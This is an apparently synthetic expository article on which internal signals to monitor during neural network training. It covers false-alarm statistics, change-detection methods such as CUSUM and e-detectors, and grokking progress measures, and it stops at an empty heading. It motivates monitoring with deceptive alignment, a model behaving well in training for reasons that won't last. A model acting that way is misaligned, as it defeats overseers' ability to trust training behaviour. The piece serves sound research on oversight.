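# Choosing which internal signals to monitor while a neural network trains

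## The problem: thousands of signals, one run, few events

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights in steps. In each step, a program feeds the network a batch of examples, scores the errors with a single number (the loss), computes which way to move each weight to reduce the loss (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in that direction. A training run is the whole sequence of steps, from random starting weights to the finished model. During the run, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash or examine earlier versions. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs with otherwise identical settings differ in both if their seeds differ.

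Developers choose how to train a network, but that doesn't tell them what it will learn. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it. They argue that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training for reasons that won't last. This makes a case for monitoring the inside of the network while it trains. An internal signal is any number, other than the headline loss and benchmark scores, that comes from the weights, gradients, activations (intermediate values on the way to an output) or output probabilities during training. These signals are easy to collect, but the first difficulty is that there are so many of them.

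### How the signals multiply

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each contain several attention heads. A head carries information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one. A tiny transformer with 8 layers of 6 heads has 48 heads, and logging five statistics for each gives 240 signals. The five might be how widely the head's attention spreads, the size of its output, the size of its gradient, how much attention it gives the previous token, and how much it gives the first token. Reading all 240 signals every ten steps over a 600-step run produces 14,400 numbers.

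In a model with 80 layers of 64 heads each, an ordinary size for a large language model, the same five statistics give 25,600 signals. Recording them at 1,000 evaluation steps produces 25.6 million numbers, not counting anything logged from the weight matrices.

An overseer has all these signals but usually only one run, with a handful of events they care about. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that training many seeds at large scale is prohibitively expensive, and plots of performance against model size usually show a single run per size. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds and found that the same settings could produce a smooth improvement with size under one seed and a sudden one under another, so someone who watches only one run can't tell which kind they have.

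### Jumps in the model and jumps in the score

The events are mostly transitions, which are comparatively fast changes in what a model can do or how it does it. Dating a transition requires a stated criterion, and the choice of criterion matters more than one might expect.

The best-known argument here is about model size rather than training time. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many such jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose the probability *p* of getting one token right rises smoothly as models grow. If a task requires *L* correct tokens and gives no partial credit, and errors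 are roughly independent, the score is about *p* to the power *L*. For a ten-token answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 moves the score from 0.1% to 3%, and raising it to 0.9 moves the score to 35%. If the score is instead the number of wrong tokens, about *L*(1 − *p*), the same models go from five errors to three to one, a linear decline as *p* rises.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" supports its mathematical argument with experiments. On arithmetic problems given to the GPT-3 family, replacing exact match with a count of token errors smoothed the performance curve, and larger test sets showed that small models that had appeared to score zero were above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language-model tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. The experiments also produced jumps in image networks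 by using a strict enough metric. The paper does not rule out real jumps.

The same algebra applies over training time. Suppose the token probability *p* follows an S-curve, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*t* − 1000)/100)), where *t* is the training step. The transition falls at step 1,000 if we date it by when *p* passes one half, and at step 1,263 if we date it by when the ten-token exact-match score does. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) instead use the point of greatest acceleration, which is the *t* that maximises [*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)], where *f* is the measure and Δ the gap between compared checkpoints. Applied to *p* with a small Δ, this criterion puts the start of the transition at step 868. A signal that crosses its threshold at step 1,100 is 100 steps late by the first criterion, 163 steps early by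 the second and 232 steps late by the third. The transition also looks sharper in the exact-match score, which takes 320 steps to climb from 10% to 90%, than in *p*, which takes 439.

A smooth loss curve can also hide abrupt changes. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A typical token's loss sat on a plateau, fell within a short stretch of training and settled on a lower plateau. Different tokens fell at different times, and these drops added up to the familiar smooth curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss by direction of movement in parameter space as well as by example. In a small model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their loss curves without the split by direction revealed which digit was being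 predicted. Using the curves split by direction also identified the skill of carrying.

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) report that measures without a hard cutoff sometimes jump, and they present their study as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues. They trained a transformer of 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, letter by letter, with five seeds, and sampled text from it during training. Between steps 230 and 250, several statistics changed together while the loss curve stayed smooth. The average length of correctly spelled words began to climb from about 1.5 letters towards 2.5, the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed, and the counts of correct words per 21-word window departed from what random scatter would produce.

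This reply is weaker than it looks. All the statistics come from generated text rather than from weights or activations, and Hong and Hong leave open how the text relates to the internals. They also count a word as correct only if every letter is right, so the all-or-nothing rule applies here too. Their default decoding always picks the most likely next letter, so a tiny shift in probabilities can change the output. Since the measures are all computed from the same generated words, the agreement among them is less surprising than it seems.

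Two studies give better evidence that scoring doesn't explain every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports checkpoints' results on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (a squared error on probabilities). On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy on long additions with a continuous error, the largest loss on any token in the answer, and their runs still fell into a cluster that had learned the skill and a cluster that hadn't. They saw the same split on MMLU after re-randomising the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model 80 times and training it further. Their results show where runs end up, but not how fast any one run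 gets there.

### What an alarm can get wrong

An alarm rule is a fixed rule, including a threshold, for when a signal counts as a warning. Its false alarm rate is the share of event-free runs on which it fires. Its miss rate is the share of runs with the event that it fails to flag. Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the event. Both rates can also be computed per checkpoint, but the results can be very different. If a rule has a 5% false alarm rate per checkpoint and each run has 100 independent checkpoints, it will raise at least one false alarm on 99% of event-free runs.

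An alarm's reliability also depends on the base rate, the share of all runs in which the event happens. Suppose the base rate is 2%, and an alarm catches 90% of events and fires on 5% of runs without one. In 1,000 runs, it fires correctly 18 times and falsely 49 times, so only 27% of its alarms are correct. In *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, Rubin (2024) warns against confusing the chance of an alarm given that nothing is happening with the chance that nothing is happening given an alarm.

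Estimating any of this takes several runs, including negative runs, in which the event never happens. Five negative runs can only give a false alarm rate of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. A single run with a single event can only give a miss rate of 0% or 100%.

### Fifty-three signals on a quiet run

Logging one statistic for each of the tiny transformer's 48 heads, plus five for the network as a whole, gives 53 signals. Suppose each has an alarm that fires falsely on 5% of runs. If the signals are independent, the chance that no alarm fires on an uneventful run is 0.95 to the power 53, or 6.6%. So there is about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm, and the average uneventful run has between two and three.

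Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. Assuming independence overstates the false-alarm rate, because heads in one network tend to move together. If all 53 signals were copies of one another, the rate would be 5%. Rubin cites a psychology simulation in which three overlapping tests, each with a 5% error rate, gave at least one false positive 9.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests. The rate for a real dashboard falls somewhere between those for identical and independent signals, and it can only be measured on negative runs. Stricter thresholds lower the rate but cause more missed and late alarms.

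Schaeffer and colleagues raise the same worry about emergent abilities. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, so some combination might well show a jump by luck. (They print the product as about a million. It is 88,000, which is plenty.)

### Forking paths

Counting signals understates the problem, because an analyst can test a single signal in many ways. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four ways to arrive at a test result. An analyst can run the only test available, choose one of several before seeing the data, run one test whose details depend on the data, or run many and report the best. They claim that researchers often let the data determine the details of their test while believing they chose the test in advance.

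Suppose an engineer looks back at a run in which a model learned some skill and notices that attention in layer 12 narrowed shortly beforehand. The engineer smooths the curve because it is noisy, starts the baseline window after the first few thousand steps because they are erratic, sets the threshold above the noise, and defines the event as the step at which accuracy passed one half. Each choice is sensible, and the engineer runs only one analysis, but if attention in layer 20 had changed first, the write-up would have been about layer 20. With 24 layers, four smoothing widths, five thresholds, three baseline windows and three definitions of the event, the engineer could have run 4,320 different analyses of this one statistic.

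Gelman and Loken take their examples from psychology. Two studies published in the same journal in 2013 looked for effects of the menstrual cycle on behaviour. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, and each found a significant result. Choosing which days to compare is like choosing a baseline window. Some researchers also search deliberately for a result. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2020), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, interviewed researchers about nine published studies, and one explained a choice of parameter settings by saying that "the chosen ones looked slightly better". The most common reason the interviewers recorded for trying an alternative analysis was to look for a desired result, but they used a convenience sample and warn against treating their figures as estimates of prevalence.

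The usual remedy is pre-registration, which means recording the signal, the threshold and the success criterion before the data exist. Using theory-derived metrics also helps, but less than it may seem to. These are metrics that a known mechanism, a mathematical theory or a prior concept picks out before anyone looks at the data. The theory might specify the quantity and even the layer, but it will rarely specify the smoothing width. Gelman and Loken argue that one scientific hypothesis generally corresponds to many statistical ones, and several of the studies they criticise started from a theory.

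Rubin disagrees with much of this, arguing that an error rate belongs to a particular inference. If any one of *k* tests is enough to trigger a decision, the error rate for that decision is 1 − (1 − α)^*k*, where α is the rate for each test. If the researcher draws a conclusion from one stated test, *k* is 1 and the rate is α, whatever else the researcher tried or might have tried. Rubin says selective reporting instead increases the risk of misinterpreting a result.

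The two positions are closer than they sound when applied to alarms. Rubin accepts that the error rate climbs when any of 53 signals on a dashboard can raise the alarm, and Gelman and Loken have no objection once a team has frozen a single rule and applies it to new runs. They disagree about the runs from which the rule came. Gelman and Loken seem to have the stronger argument there, at least for an overseer, who wants to know how often the rule will fire on the next quiet run, because a threshold tuned to clear the noise in old runs will tend to look better on those runs than on new ones. They do allow that multiplicity matters much less when effects are large and measurements precise, so a signal that changes tenfold at every transition can remain credible after a good deal of flexible analysis.

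### Logging, alarming and claiming

Much of the confusion about monitoring comes from treating three decisions as one. The first is what to log. Logging a useless signal only uses some storage and computing time. But if a team doesn't log a useful one, it can recover that signal only at steps where it saved checkpoints, and some quantities, such as the gradient on a particular batch, may be impossible to recover. It therefore makes sense to keep an exploratory dashboard, a large set of signals to search for patterns during or after the run.

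Fewer signals should trigger alarms than appear on the dashboard, because each added alarm signal produces more false alarms, and people who have chased several of those stop responding. A signal needs a fixed rule and a measured false alarm rate before it is used for alarms, and most signals on the dashboard will never have either.

The last decision is what to claim afterwards. A search through 25,600 signals will nearly always find one that moved before the transition in the run being studied. To claim that this signal gives warning of such transitions in future runs, researchers need to test it on new seeds, using a criterion for the event that was fixed before those runs. They also need to check that the pattern doesn't appear in a null model, such as an untrained network with random weights.

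## What uninformative signals cost an alarm system

The arithmetic for 53 signals treated each run as a single test, in which an alarm either fires at some point or doesn't. A real monitor takes a new reading at every evaluation, and each reading can trigger the alarm. Statisticians have worked on this problem, which they call sequential (or quickest) change detection, since the 1920s, when factories wanted to know as early as possible that a process had gone out of control. Their results can be used to calculate how much each uninformative signal worsens the alarm system's performance.

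### Watching one signal

Suppose a signal's readings follow one probability distribution, *f*₀, while nothing is happening, and another, *f*₁, after the change. For each new reading *x*, the score ln[*f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*)] is positive if the reading fits the change better and negative if it fits the quiet state better. The standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds up these scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

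*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln[*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ)]), with *W*₀ = 0.

The alarm fires when *W* passes a threshold *b*. Without the floor at zero, a thousand normal readings would build up a large negative total, which evidence of a real change would have to cancel before the alarm could fire.

If a signal has bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of one, and its mean rises from 0 to 1, the score for a reading *x* is *x* − 0.5. Successive readings of 0.2, −0.4, 1.1, 1.6 and 0.7 then take *W* to 0, 0, 0.6, 1.7 and 1.9.

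Raising the threshold *b* makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Let γ be the average number of evaluations we want before a false alarm. Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in their survey, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, that setting *b* = ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ. After the change, *W* rises on average by *D* per evaluation, where *D* is the mean score under *f*₁ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions). The delay is therefore about ln γ/*D*. For a shift of μ standard deviations, *D* = μ²/2, so a shift of one standard deviation gives *D* = 0.5. If γ = 10,000, detecting that shift takes about 9.2/0.5, or 18 evaluations.

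Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, judged each rule by its delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable readings. By this worst-case standard, CUSUM has the shortest possible delay to first order, that is, ignoring terms that grow more slowly than ln γ.

### Watching a thousand

Suppose each of *K* independent signals has its own CUSUM, and only one of the signals will change. In a quiet run, the wait for a false alarm on a single signal is roughly exponential with mean γ. The wait for the first false alarm across all *K* signals is the minimum of *K* such waits, which has a mean of about γ/*K*. With 1,000 signals and γ = 10,000, there is a false alarm about every 10 evaluations.

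To get back to one in 10,000 overall, each signal needs an average of 10 million evaluations between its own false alarms. This raises the threshold from ln γ to ln γ + ln *K*, and the delay becomes

(ln γ + ln *K*)/*D*.

For 1,000 signals that is about 32 evaluations. The same calculation for the other dashboards described so far, again with a shift of one standard deviation and γ = 10,000, gives:

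| Signals watched | Evaluations between false alarms, threshold uncorrected | Evaluations to detect the change, threshold corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 18 |
| 53 | 189 | 26 |
| 240 | 42 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 |
| 25,600 | less than 1 | 39 |

Simulations agree well with the formula. Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, simulated 100 streams, one of which shifted, with an average of 5,000 readings between false alarms. Their rule tracked the largest single-stream statistic and had to estimate the size of the shift. It took 25.5 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the formula gives 26.2. For a shift of 0.7 standard deviations, it took 49.6 readings, while the formula gives 53.6.

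Useless signals ruin an alarm if nobody corrects the threshold, but with the correction they add surprisingly little delay. Each doubling of the number of signals adds ln 2/*D* evaluations, or 1.4 in this example. If a theory narrows the 1,000 signals to 10, including the one that changes, watching only those 10 saves about 9 evaluations. The quality of the best signal matters more. If the 1,000 include a signal that shifts by two standard deviations, *D* rises to 2 and the delay falls to 8 evaluations, which is shorter than the delay with a single theory-derived signal with *D* = 0.5.

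An overseer can monitor all the signals and still favor the theory's 10, because signals can have different thresholds. Halme and Koivunen describe rules that weight possible changes by how plausible they are beforehand. If the theory's 10 signals get half of the false-alarm allowance and the other 990 get the other half, a change in one of the 10 takes 24 evaluations to detect instead of 32. A change in one of the 990 takes 34, so the added delay is small if the theory is wrong.

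How much the 14 extra evaluations matter depends on the lead time. If a signal starts to move 25 evaluations before the event, monitoring it alone gives a warning in time, but monitoring it among 1,000 signals does not. The added delay is longer when the shift is smaller. With a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, the delay rises from 461 evaluations for one signal to 806 for 1,000, which is most of a 1,000-evaluation run. With a shift of five standard deviations, either alarm fires within an evaluation or two.

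### When several signals move

A transition will often change more than one signal, and combining the evidence from those signals then helps. *Efficient scalable schemes for monitoring a large number of data streams* (Mei, 2010) proposed adding the CUSUMs of all the streams and comparing the sum with one threshold. Uninformative signals impair detection more with this method because each one adds noise to the sum. In Xie and Siegmund's simulations, Mei's sum took 53.2 readings to detect a change in one stream of 100, twice as long as watching the largest statistic. The sum was faster when more streams changed. It took 9.6 readings compared with 12.6 when ten changed, and 3.0 compared with 7.2 when all 100 changed.

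Xie and Siegmund's own method assumes that some fraction of the streams will change and gives less weight to streams that show little sign of change. With the fraction set at 10%, it took 31.6 readings to detect a change in one stream, 6.7 in ten and 2.0 in all 100. It is never far behind the fastest method, though it isn't the fastest for a single stream. It therefore seems well suited to cases where you can't say how many attention heads a transition will involve.

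Halme and Koivunen give a lower bound on delay for the case where neither the affected streams nor the sizes of their shifts are known. For some pattern of change, any rule's delay must include an extra term, (*K*/2) ln ln γ, on top of ln γ. With 1,000 signals and γ = 10,000, the extra term is about 1,110, while ln γ is 9.2. The bound holds only as γ becomes very large, so these figures are not forecasts. But the small ln *K* penalty clearly depends on looking for a change in one signal rather than for any pattern of change.

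### What training does to the assumptions

The formula assumes independent signals, independent readings, and a known, stable distribution for the quiet state. Training violates all three assumptions, and the consequences of each violation are very different.

Correlation between signals is the smallest problem because it makes false alarms rarer than the correction assumes, as with the overlapping tests that Rubin cites. Even if all 1,000 signals were copies of one another, the only harm would be a delay of 32 evaluations instead of 18.

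Correlation over time within one signal is much worse, because CUSUM counts each reading as new evidence. Suppose heavy smoothing makes a signal stay at nearly the same value for stretches of ten evaluations. A value 1.5 standard deviations above the mean then adds 1.0 to the total ten times, which passes the threshold of 9.2. About 7% of stretches reach such a value by chance, so false alarms occur at least once every 150 evaluations on average, instead of once every 10,000.

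Drift is an even worse problem, because many internal signals, such as the size of the weights, move steadily throughout training. If a signal rises by a thousandth of a standard deviation per evaluation, its mean passes 0.5 at evaluation 500, and from then on the average score is positive. By about evaluation 640, drift alone has pushed the total past 9.2, even though nothing has happened. Subtracting the expected drift helps, but requires estimating it from earlier runs.

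Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tried standard detectors on real training runs with signals of this kind. The networks were small image encoders, trained without labels on synthetic pictures. Kakati knew which factors had generated each picture, and so could measure how well those factors could be read from the network's features. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this measure fell abruptly and stayed down. Kakati also followed eleven signals that need no labels, including the training loss, and most of them kept improving. At every checkpoint after the decline, eight of the eleven had better values in the declining runs than in the others.

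Kakati then applied CUSUM and two similar methods to every signal, with thresholds set on control runs that used a different distribution of shapes. The best pairings of signal and method, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) of the decline in 9 of 26 cases. They also raised alarms on some runs that never declined. Kakati notes that other detectors might do better. But the main problem seems to be the signals, and no threshold can make up for a signal that carries little information about the decline. One signal caught most declines with few false alarms, but only because Kakati had mistakenly computed it using the hidden factors, which aren't available in a real training run.

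### Alarms without a known quiet state

Mei (2006) observed in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* that most research in this area sets the false-alarm frequency for one given distribution of the signal before a change. Nobody has such a distribution for an attention head. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) offers a method that requires less knowledge of that distribution.

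It helps to think of a gambler who bets on each reading. The gambler stakes half of the money in hand on the next reading being above its usual level, so the money grows by half after a correct guess and shrinks by half after a wrong one. If a reading above the usual level is no more likely than one below, the gambler can't expect a profit. One new unit of money arrives before each bet, so that a late change gets a fresh stake. With *L* standing for the multiplier, 1.5 or 0.5, the total is

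*M*ₜ = (*M*ₜ₋₁ + 1) × *L*ₜ, with *M*₀ = 0.

While nothing happens, the expected total can't exceed the expected number of bets, whatever rule the gambler uses for stopping. Any non-negative quantity with this property is an e-detector. If the system raises the alarm when *M* reaches γ, the total is then at least γ, so the expected number of bets before the alarm is also at least γ. This is the same guarantee as CUSUM's, but it doesn't require a formula for *f*₀ or independent readings.

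The drawback is a slower alarm. When a bell-shaped signal shifts up by one standard deviation, 84% of readings land above the old mean, and the gambler's log-money grows by about 0.23 per evaluation, compared with 0.5 for CUSUM. The delay rises from about 18 evaluations to 40 for one signal, and from 32 to 70 for 1,000 signals. If the user can assume more about the signal, better bets bring the delay closer to CUSUM's. Shin and colleagues applied such a bet to the score margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average before the change was −1 or worse. Set to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, the detector picked up the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season.

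The guarantee still depends on an assumption about the quiet state, which must hold given everything seen so far. If a reading above the usual level makes another one likely, or if the usual level drifts upwards, the gambler profits while nothing is happening and the guarantee fails.

### Correcting for many signals

Adding ln *K* to the threshold is the sequential form of the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of tests. To limit the chance of any false alarm to 5% across 1,000 signals, each signal is allowed a 0.005% chance. The signals need not be independent, but each must have a valid error rate. The count should include every alarm rule rather than every signal, so a signal monitored at four smoothing widths counts four times.

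The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false detections among all detections, at a chosen level α. A signal's p-value is the chance of a reading at least as extreme if nothing has happened. The procedure sorts the *K* signals' p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *r* at which the p-value is at most *r*α/*K*, and flags the first *r* signals. With α = 5% and 1,000 signals, Bonferroni flags only p-values below 0.00005, but if 40 signals have p-values of 0.002 or less, Benjamini–Hochberg flags all 40. This helps identify which heads took part in a transition. On a quiet run, every detection is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of raising any alarm, and Benjamini–Hochberg limits that chance to α, as Bonferroni does.

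Benjamini–Hochberg also needs all the p-values at once, and its usual guarantee assumes they are independent or positively related. Repeating it at every evaluation and acting on the first alarm breaks the guarantee. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, simulated 100 streams over 400 readings with no change in any of them. A method that held the false discovery rate at 5% at each fixed time raised a false alarm at some point in 91% of runs.

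Online methods handle tests that arrive one after another. The simplest, alpha-spending, divides a fixed error budget over all future tests. If the *t*-th test gets a share of 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) of a 5% budget, the first test gets 2.5% and the thousandth only 0.000005%. In alpha-investing, which Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) review in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, each detection adds to the remaining budget, so testing can go on indefinitely if detections continue.

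Detections are rare in a training run. After a long stretch without any, the thresholds shrink almost to zero and the method misses the next anomaly. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues call this α-death in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021). They report that anomalies usually make up less than 1% of monitored data, and in a run with two transitions in 1,000 evaluations the share is only 0.2%. They gradually reduce the weight of old decisions, which keeps the thresholds above a fixed minimum. Dependence is another difficulty, since the standard proofs require independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the proofs for two widely used methods to p-values that are positively related to their near neighbours.

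E-detectors probably suit a training run best. Dandapanthula and Ramdas run one per signal and divide the allowed chance of a false alarm during the run by the number of signals and by the planned number of evaluations. With 1,000 signals, 1,000 evaluations and an allowed chance of 5%, each e-detector's threshold is 1,000 × 1,000/0.05, or 20 million. The signals can depend on one another in any way, provided each e-detector's guarantee holds given the readings of all the others. If the shift has a known size and *D* = 0.5, detection takes about 34 evaluations.

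In their simulations of 100 streams, thresholds that ignored the number of streams produced an alarm in 97% of quiet runs. Multiplying the thresholds by 100 cut this to 3.1% but slowed detection. When ten streams shifted by half a standard deviation, flagging eight of them took 104 readings instead of 61. A version based on Benjamini–Hochberg, which lowers the threshold as more streams show evidence, took 85 readings with the same false-alarm rate.

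### One run, and rare events

The average number of evaluations between false alarms, γ, is of little use to someone watching a single run. If the waits between false alarms are exponentially distributed, γ = 10,000 means that about 9.5% of negative runs lasting 1,000 evaluations will have a false alarm. Training tends to violate the assumptions behind this estimate, so it needs to be checked on actual negative runs.

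If an alarm has a false alarm rate of *p* per run, the chance that it stays silent on *n* negative runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if it raises no false alarms in 30 negative runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is roughly 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 silent runs. The 3/*n* approximation overstates the limit for very small samples, giving 60% for five silent runs when the exact figure is 45%. The limit applies only if the team fixed the alarm rule before those runs and the runs resemble the one that matters. Thirty runs of small models don't bound the false alarm rate on a frontier model, which may be trained only once.

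Rare events raise the standard further, which is why the alarm described earlier, with a 2% base rate, was right only 27% of the time. In general, if a fraction π of runs has the event, the alarm catches a fraction *s* of them, and it fires on a fraction *f* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are correct is

π*s*/(π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested monitors on 100 failed and 200 healthy language-model training runs, with thresholds meant to allow one false alarm per five healthy runs. Large language models that read the full record of a run caught between 22% and 36% of the failures. At the intended false-alarm rate, a monitor that caught 36% would raise 36 correct alarms and 40 false ones on those 300 runs, so nearly half of its alarms would be correct. If one run in fifty failed, the same monitor would raise 36 correct alarms and 980 false ones over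 5,000 runs, and only 3.5% of its alarms would be correct.

Solving the formula for the false alarm rate also shows how much testing an alarm needs. The alarm that was right 27% of the time would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to 1.8% to be right at least half the time, and demonstrating that rate takes about 160 negative runs with no false alarms. A laboratory can do this with small models, but no one will train 160 frontier models to calibrate an alarm.

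### What saved checkpoints can replace

A team that saves checkpoints doesn't have to think of every signal in advance, because the weights at one step and a chosen set of inputs determine every activation, attention pattern, output probability and gradient on those inputs. Kakati measured readability by freezing the encoder at each saved checkpoint and fitting simple readouts to its features. Kakati also released the checkpoints, so anyone can compute a twelfth signal on the same declines.

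Checkpoints take up far more room than logs. A model with 80 layers of 64 heads might have 70 billion weights, which fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Resuming training exactly also requires the optimizer's state, which for the most common optimizer includes two running averages per weight. A checkpoint that stores these averages and a precise copy of the weights, at four bytes per number, takes 840 gigabytes. A thousand such checkpoints take 840 terabytes, while the 25.6 million readings from the large dashboard fit in about 100 megabytes.

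Cost therefore limits how often teams save checkpoints, so they have little record of what happens in between. If a team saves every 1,000 steps, a gradient spike that lasts 50 steps will usually fall between checkpoints, as would the 20-step transition that Hong and Hong reported. Sparse checkpoints also make it hard to test an alarm after the fact. A detector that needs 32 readings would need checkpoints from 32,000 steps of training, but a live log with a reading every ten steps would supply enough in 320 steps.

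A team can sometimes fill a gap by restarting from the checkpoint before it and repeating the steps. This takes computing time and requires the optimizer's state, the exact order of the data and the state of every random number generator. Even then, the repeat may differ slightly from the original, because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Those differences can grow over many steps, and if the event depended on them, it may not recur.

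## Modular addition: signals derived from a reverse-engineered algorithm

An alarm is fastest when its signal changes a lot at the event. One way to find such a signal is to work out how a network does its task and then measure the parts of that mechanism directly. Researchers have done this most completely for small networks trained on modular addition.

These networks show grokking. They reach near-perfect accuracy on their training examples but keep getting new examples wrong for a long time, then start getting them right fairly quickly. Training loss and training accuracy don't predict this change, so grokking is a good test for internal signals.

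Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, so the answer is 17. The network trained on about 3,830 (30%) of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and was tested on the rest. Each step used all the training pairs, so an epoch was a single step. Training also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The network soon memorized the training pairs, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%.

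### The algorithm inside the network

A clock face adds modulo 12, so 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The trained network does something similar with 113 positions and several clocks, each with a different frequency. At frequency *k*, adding 1 to a number turns the hand by *k*/113 of a full circle, so the number *a* corresponds to the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113.

The network first looks up the sine and cosine of this angle for both inputs. Its middle layers then multiply and combine these values to get the angle of the sum, using the standard identities

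cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) + cos(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*).

The last step gives each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. The network adds these scores over a few "key frequencies", which in the main run were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

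One frequency isn't enough because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For 50 + 80, the correct answer is 17, but the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. At frequency 35, 25 scores −0.990. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 25 scores 1.4 and 17 scores 5.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies from the network's outputs. In four further runs with different seeds, deleting the key frequencies raised the test loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the loss of 4.7 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by at least 70% in all five runs. So the network depends on these frequencies, and the rest of its output is mostly noise.

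### Restricted and excluded loss

The same deletions give two internal signals that anyone with saved checkpoints can compute. Let *z* be the network's raw output scores for a pair of inputs. A Fourier transform splits *z* into waves in *a* and *b*. Let *z*ₖₑᵧ be the part made of cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) at the key frequencies, let *z*₀ be the constant part, and let ℓ be the usual loss against the correct answer. Then

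restricted loss = average of ℓ(*z*₀ + *z*ₖₑᵧ)

excluded loss = average over the training pairs of ℓ(*z* − *z*ₖₑᵧ).

Restricted loss measures how well the network would do with only the addition circuit, the parts that carry out the algorithm. Excluded loss measures how well it would do on the training pairs without that circuit. Memorized answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing the five that the circuit uses has little effect on them. Once the network relies on the circuit, removing it should raise the loss a lot.

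In the main run, these signals divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the circuit grows while the test loss barely moves, because the memorized answers still interfere with the outputs for new pairs. The circuit produces correct answers with smaller weights than memorization needs, so weight decay favours it and eventually removes the memorized answers. The sudden improvement in the test score comes from this removal, which happens after the network has built the circuit.

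Nanda and colleagues also trained a network without weight decay. It never generalized, and its excluded loss never rose. The signal was therefore correct in this case, but one run without a false alarm is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 95%. Networks trained on only 10% or 20% of the pairs also failed to generalize within 40,000 epochs, so they could be used to test the signal further.

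### Progress measures and sparse parities

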